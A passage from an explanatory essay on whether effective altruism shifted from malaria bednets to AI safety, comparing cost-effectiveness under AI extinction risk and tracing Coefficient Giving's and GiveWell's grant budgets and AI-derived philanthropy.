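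Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions fall short of that. Their 0.001 points would avert about 82,000 deaths, a third as many as nets. The inputs that make AI work 4,000 times better than nets on the restricted estimate make it three times worse when only living people count. But 0.1% was their minimum, and the result changes quickly as the risk goes up:

| Chance that AI kills everyone now alive | Share of that risk $1 billion must remove to match nets | Deaths averted if $1 billion removes 1% of it |
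|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 82,000 |
| 1% | 0.3% | 820,000 |
| 5% | 0.06% | 4.1 million |
| 10% | 0.03% | 8.2 million |

The argument doesn't depend on space settlement, digital minds or the value of creating new people. A contractualist may still object to adding up small risks, but two people who both want to save as many living people as possible would disagree only about facts: how likely the catastrophe is within their lifetimes and how much of that risk money can remove. A high estimate of the risk doesn't necessarily favour funding AI safety, since people who think catastrophe is nearly certain often think little can prevent it. Nobody could observe the risk falling by 0.003 points, so a donor has to judge AI safety projects by argument and intermediate results.

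The assumed cost of saving a life with nets is also a little low, because spending a full $1 billion would require buying nets for countries where malaria is less deadly than in the Congo.

Accounting for age does not change the break-even reduction much. Coefficient Giving (2026) expects most of the deaths averted by its Congo grant to be among children under five, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill people of all ages. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the average remaining life of people now alive at about 40 years. If a child saved by a net gains 50 years, the break-even reduction rises by a quarter, to about 0.0037 percentage points. It would fall under the time-relative interest account, which gives less weight to an infant's death.

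Bostrom also points out that the calculation leaves out the people who would die while superintelligence was delayed. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. If so, safety work that delayed a successful superintelligence by a day and a half would lead to about as many deaths as $1 billion spent on nets would prevent. In his models, waiting is still best when the risk is high and research is steadily reducing it, but usually for less than ten years.

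### What fast AI progress does to the value of a net

Some donors think fast AI progress is a reason to give to global health sooner. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, a forum post from early 2025, argues that if superintelligence goes horribly, the donor won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need the help very badly. A commenter described a possible intermediate outcome in which AI makes most people's labour nearly worthless, and a donor who had saved would have more capital when it mattered.

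An AI catastrophe would cut short the lives that nets save, but a small chance of one takes little off the value of a net. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in ten years. If it did, a child saved today would gain 10 years of life instead of 50, so the risk lowers the net's expected value by 8%. A comment on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (TAI is transformative AI) similarly argues that the value of life-saving charities should be discounted only for the chance of catastrophe, and may need to be raised if the survivors would live longer and better lives.

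That premium could be large. Bostrom calculates that people would live about 1,400 years on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. A 10% chance of such a life would raise the child's expected gain from 50 years to about 185.

Cleo Nardo uses the same idea to compare nets with cash transfers, in a model where extra years and extra wellbeing count for less the more a person already has. Without superintelligence, cash does 2.5 times as much good as nets. With a 50% chance of superintelligence in 50 years, nets do about twice as much good as cash, and the two are equal when the chance is roughly 25%. Nardo calls the inputs "completely made up", and the model leaves out catastrophe.

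The prospect of people living for centuries strengthens the case for nets over cash, but it does little to favour nets over AI safety, because everyone now alive would stand to gain the same centuries. It also gives donors a reason to fund research on ageing instead. *Are you sure you want to donate to the Against Malaria Foundation* calculates that one extra year of life for 8 billion people is worth about as much as $800 billion given to AMF.

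AI could also make nets unnecessary by producing a cure for malaria. Nets bought today would lose their value only if the cure reached their users within about three years. In a 2026 call for proposals from Coefficient Giving, Deena Mousa accepts that AI might compress decades of biomedical progress into a few years. But clinical trials, regulatory review and manufacturing may speed up much less, so the hard part would be getting treatments approved and delivered to the poor. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) adds that drug companies will keep favouring the diseases of richer patients unless someone pays them to do otherwise, and that new medicines still need trained staff and working supply chains.

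In 2022, *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* suggested that if a cure is coming soon, it might even be better to buy cheaper nets that last only a year. AGI is AI that can do most of what people can. In August that year, an AMF staff member, giving a personal view in *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?*, thought it right to keep working hard against malaria until AGI arrives.

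If advanced AI arrives soon, it is a bigger threat to the slower benefits in GiveWell's estimate, mainly the children's higher earnings as adults. By the time they grow up, AI may have made those earnings unimportant or killed everyone. The Congo grant would still score about nine times the benchmark on averted deaths alone, which is above GiveWell's funding bar.

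## Whether effective altruism left bednets for AI

Effective altruists still pay for nets. Their giving to global health grew in 2025, and in 2026 their largest funder promised billions more. But that funder's AI safety budget has also grown quickly, and AI has influenced effective altruists' careers more than their giving. Whether the movement "left" bednets depends on whether one considers its grants, its members' stated priorities or the jobs they take.

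### Where the money went up to 2025

The bleakest recent count comes from Jacob Davis's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (Jacobin, 2026). By his count, Coefficient Giving made roughly $840 million of grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million (58%) went to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly to AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development.

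Davis took the numbers from a website that collects whatever grant data funders publish. Its creator announced the site in the forum post *EA Grants Database*. Published grants are an incomplete record. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a total of over $1 billion for the year, so the count misses at least $160 million.

Much of the missing money seems to have gone to global health. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, a memo for Giving What We Can, Moore (2026) estimates that about 35% of Coefficient Giving's 2025 money went to global health and about 50% to global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. Out of $1 billion, that is about $350 million for global health and $500 million for catastrophic risks. The $500 million nearly matches Davis's figure, but the $350 million is more than double his.

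The funder's records fit the higher figure better. Coefficient Giving approved over $400 million in 2025 for people and farm animals together, according to its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). Moore assigns about 10% of its total giving to animals, which leaves some $300 million for people, though part of that may have paid for things other than health. Davis is right that catastrophic risks received more than global health, but the ratio was probably nearer 1.4 to 1 than the 3.3 to 1 his figures imply.

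However, funding for AI safety was growing fast. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. By Moore's figures, its total giving rose by about $350 million in 2025, so AI accounted for roughly half the growth.

GiveWell, which gives only to global health, was also growing. GiveWell (2026) reports that it directed $427 million in its 2025 metrics year (February 2025 to January 2026) and expects the programmes it funded to save 86,000 lives. It raised $616 million, 49% more than the year before. Part of GiveWell's money comes from Coefficient Giving, so adding the two organisations' totals would count some dollars twice.

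Moore's estimate, which removes that overlap, covers more than 70 organisations that together moved about $2 billion in 2025. About half went to global health, and the share for catastrophic risks rose to 30%, from 20% in 2024. The shift of money towards AI in 2025 took place mainly inside Coefficient Giving. Among the other organisations, global health's share rose from about 60% to 70%, while the share for catastrophic risks fell from about 20% to 10%.

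Incomplete data can easily suggest a retreat from nets, as some earlier figures did. The forum post *Historical EA funding data* (2025) at first concluded that AI was displacing global health that year. Its author withdrew some of the conclusions after commenters supplied figures for unpublished grants and other funders. One commenter calculated from the post's data that grants for global health fell by 9% between 2022 and 2024, while grants for the long term fell by 13%.

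### The billions promised in 2026

Coefficient Giving had planned to give $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. On 23 July it raised the sum to $1 billion, in partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls this "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state".

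The surge lasted longer than that. On 30 November, Otis Reid, who leads the funder's work on global health and wellbeing, promised $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028 (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). The promises for 2026 through 2028 total $4.5 billion.

AI safety spending rose at the same time:

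| Coefficient Giving's money for | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $351 million | Over $1 billion, by its own forecast |
| Biosecurity | $65 million | Over $150 million, with months still to go |
| Global health | About $350 million | $1 billion promised to GiveWell's recommendations, plus other grants |

On these figures, both AI safety and global health roughly tripled, so neither gained much share from the other. But the AI figures count grants that Coefficient Giving approved, while the $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations is a budget. In the eleven months to 30 November, Coefficient Giving funded 30 grants from that budget, worth $373.4 million. It committed nearly as much, $352 million, to AI safety in August alone. AI was still well ahead in 2026 when measured by grants made.

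Global health may overtake AI safety in 2027. If Coefficient Giving splits the malaria money evenly between the two years, GiveWell will have about $2.5 billion from Coefficient Giving that year. AI safety funding would need to grow two and a half times again to keep up.

The malaria money will pay for more than nets. Coefficient Giving will give it to GiveWell, which will make the grants, some of them through the Malaria Impact Accelerator, a new partnership with the Global Fund. The Global Fund (2026) announced the first $55 million on the same day, for prevention and treatment in African countries. The accelerator will focus on fewer countries than the Global Fund's regular budget does, and on ones with heavier malaria burdens. That avoids the limit on what any one country can receive, but the grants could still displace money from other donors.

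Nets remain a large part of the work. The year's grants that Reid lists include $62.6 million for Malaria Consortium, a charity that will distribute more than 16 million nets in four Nigerian states.

A bigger budget also does less good per dollar, because the best opportunities run out first. Coefficient Giving halved its bar for global health grants in 2026 and now pays up to $100 for a year of healthy life. It estimates that this bar is about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, lower than GiveWell's own bar of 6 times. A grant that barely met GiveWell's bar, with the same mix of benefits as the Congo grant, would cost about $11,000 per death averted, compared with $4,100 for the Congo grant.

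### Why the funder is spending more on both

Coefficient Giving expects much more money for global health in the next few years, from Good Ventures and from others. Based on its modelling, it thinks funders do the most good by spreading money over time, so it wants to spend its own money now, while lives are cheaper to save. Charities also need time to hire staff and enter new regions before they can use larger sums. Tuna and Moskovitz have long wanted to give faster, too. Good Ventures' available assets had grown by about 50% since the end of 2023, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

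AI was a secondary reason for the organisation to give more to bednets, since the poor may need less aid later if AI goes well. Reid and Alexander Berger, its chief executive, disagree about how soon AI might transform the economy.

Some effective altruists thought the July increase was a mistake. Dalva, an EA Forum user, argued that over ten years donations would do more good in AI, biosecurity, American democracy, reproductive technology or new farming technology. Another user replied that the funder had far more than $1 billion to give away, so the increase might not take money from those causes. Dalva had assumed that it would, and was "much less opposed" to the increase if it did not. A third user cited a post in which Moskovitz confirmed that budgets were surging in every category.

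That reply holds for 2026. Coefficient Giving says the main limit on its AI and biosecurity work is staff time, and funding grants that GiveWell has already investigated takes little staff time. The reply is weaker over a decade, because a dollar that buys nets now cannot fund AI safety in 2030. Berger acknowledges in his letter that the organisation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions" between causes. Someone who accepts the case for AI risk and expects good projects to appear later could still reasonably object to buying nets now.

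### Priorities and careers

Stated priorities changed more slowly than spending on AI. In the EA Survey, a regular poll of the movement, global poverty was still the most popular single cause in 2019, although support for work on AI risk had been rising. The most involved respondents tended to favour AI and the long term more than newcomers did. People choose whether to take part, so the results may not represent everyone who gives.

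Moore estimates that, excluding Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, about 40% of donations in 2025 went to global health, 20% to catastrophic risks (down from 30% in 2024) and 20% to climate change. A few large donors can shift these shares, so they are a poor guide to what a typical member believes, but they don't suggest a general move away from bednets.

Leaders' opinions did shift toward AI. Berger spent most of his time at Coefficient Giving on global health and at first doubted that AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. For several years he half expected AI progress to slow, but by March 2026 he regarded continued fast progress as the default.

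Career advice shifted furthest toward AI. 80,000 Hours, the movement's best-known careers service, was open to any cause in 2012, but in March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. For newcomers looking for advice, this probably mattered more than any change in grants.

AI safety training programmes have also grown. In 2019 Coefficient Giving, then Open Philanthropy, gave $250,000 to a student side project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, accepts 4 to 7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That figure measures how well MATS places people who chose to apply to an AI safety programme, not how many of them would otherwise have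 gone into global health.

Comparing careers also makes bednets look more neglected than they are, because the two causes have different staffing needs. The Against Malaria Foundation has only about 15 employees, yet its *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) reports $347 million in donations for the 2026 financial year, including the GiveWell grant. Few of the people who hand out its nets would call themselves effective altruists. AI safety research needs specialists, and Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to staff them. A movement that thought the two causes equally important might still send most of its graduates to AI and much of its money to malaria.

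### How AI came to pay for nets

The July announcement attributed much of the expected new funding to "some extremely volatile assets", without naming them. In *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026), Jack Lewars, who helps to run a global health fund, took these to be AI wealth and concluded that "AI wealth and short AI timelines are now setting budgets for bednets". Berger's letter supports that reading, since it says the AI boom seems likely to produce a surge of new philanthropy.

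Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimates that new money could reach $40 billion a year, depending on the stock-market listings of two AI companies. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Moore notes that some of the newly rich gave effectively long before they had much to give. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, took Giving What We Can's pledge as a student, and others have given through GiveWell for years.

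Amodei's interest in global health charities is well documented. In *My donation for 2009*, published on GiveWell's blog two years after his 2008 comment about nets, Amodei (2010) explained how he had chosen a charity. He wrote the post more than a decade before he co-founded Anthropic, so he did not take up evidence-based giving to improve an AI company's image. The post is weaker evidence of where he will give now, because he has since spent years on AI and may rank the causes differently.

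Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) divides the uncertainty about future funding into three parts: what the assets will be worth, how much their owners will soon give away, and how much of that will go to global health and wellbeing. A low value for any one of these would leave funding well below the forecast. Coefficient Giving thinks funding could be low or zero, but is equally likely to be much larger than it expects.

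In October 2026, AMF announced that it could use $4 to $5 billion of new funding over six years, roughly four times everything it had raised since it began. That would be about $670 to $830 million a year, around twice its annual record. The figure is AMF's own estimate of its capacity, and GiveWell would still need to judge whether the later billions bought as much protection as the first.

The pessimistic case is worse for nets than for many other purchases because nets wear out. If AI wealth pays for one round and then disappears, families will lose their protection unless another funder steps in. Lewars also argues that Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, the movement's two largest funders, now depend on the same volatile source of money. Lewars disclosed an interest, since the essay advises large donors to build up other organisations and the global health fund could benefit. But both budgets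 would still fall if AI shares crashed.

### Do ties to the AI industry compromise the movement?

Davis thinks the damage has already happened. In the Jacobin article, he describes effective altruism as a subculture around the tech industry whose AI safety money largely pays for its own members' conferences, fellowships and think tanks. He argues that AI safety also fails the movement's own tests for a good cause. It isn't tractable, because nobody has a reliable technical plan for making AI safe. It isn't neglected either, because Anthropic, which he counts as a leading safety organisation, opened its stock offering at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion.

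The argument about neglect is weak. Investors fund the products Anthropic sells, and Davis notes that most effective altruists think making AI more capable works against making it safe. The argument about tractability is more evenly balanced. In the letter, Berger argues that by early 2025 better models had made safety experiments easier, leaving money and talent as the main bottlenecks. Neither Davis nor Berger can point to a measured change in the risk.

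Davis is more persuasive when he observes that safety research often improves the product. He gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. A donor who funds such work may speed up the technology they fear, while buying nets carries no comparable danger.

The ties also create conflicts of interest. MATS alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest AI companies, and Coefficient Giving competes for recruits with companies that can pay them millions of dollars a year. Donors who own shares in those companies may soon fund research into whether governments should restrain the companies. Coefficient Giving also invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety and could gain from the policies its grantees recommend.

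In October 2026, Coefficient Giving committed to immediately donate to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) any shares it receives from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies. AMF's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says the policy is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work "credibly independent", so that by default neither it nor Good Ventures has a financial interest in the companies it funds. AMF is a sensible recipient because it has no part in AI policy. AMF does not expect cash from the shares for some time, and nobody yet knows what they will be worth.

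The policy deals with only one of the conflicts. It does not cover shares that other donors own, or the prospect of large gifts from people at Anthropic, which could make grantees reluctant to criticise the company even if nobody asks them to hold back. Coefficient Giving wants global health to depend less on any single funder, including itself. More funders would protect funding for nets if one donor changed its mind, but not if AI shares fell and the new donors' wealth also came from AI.
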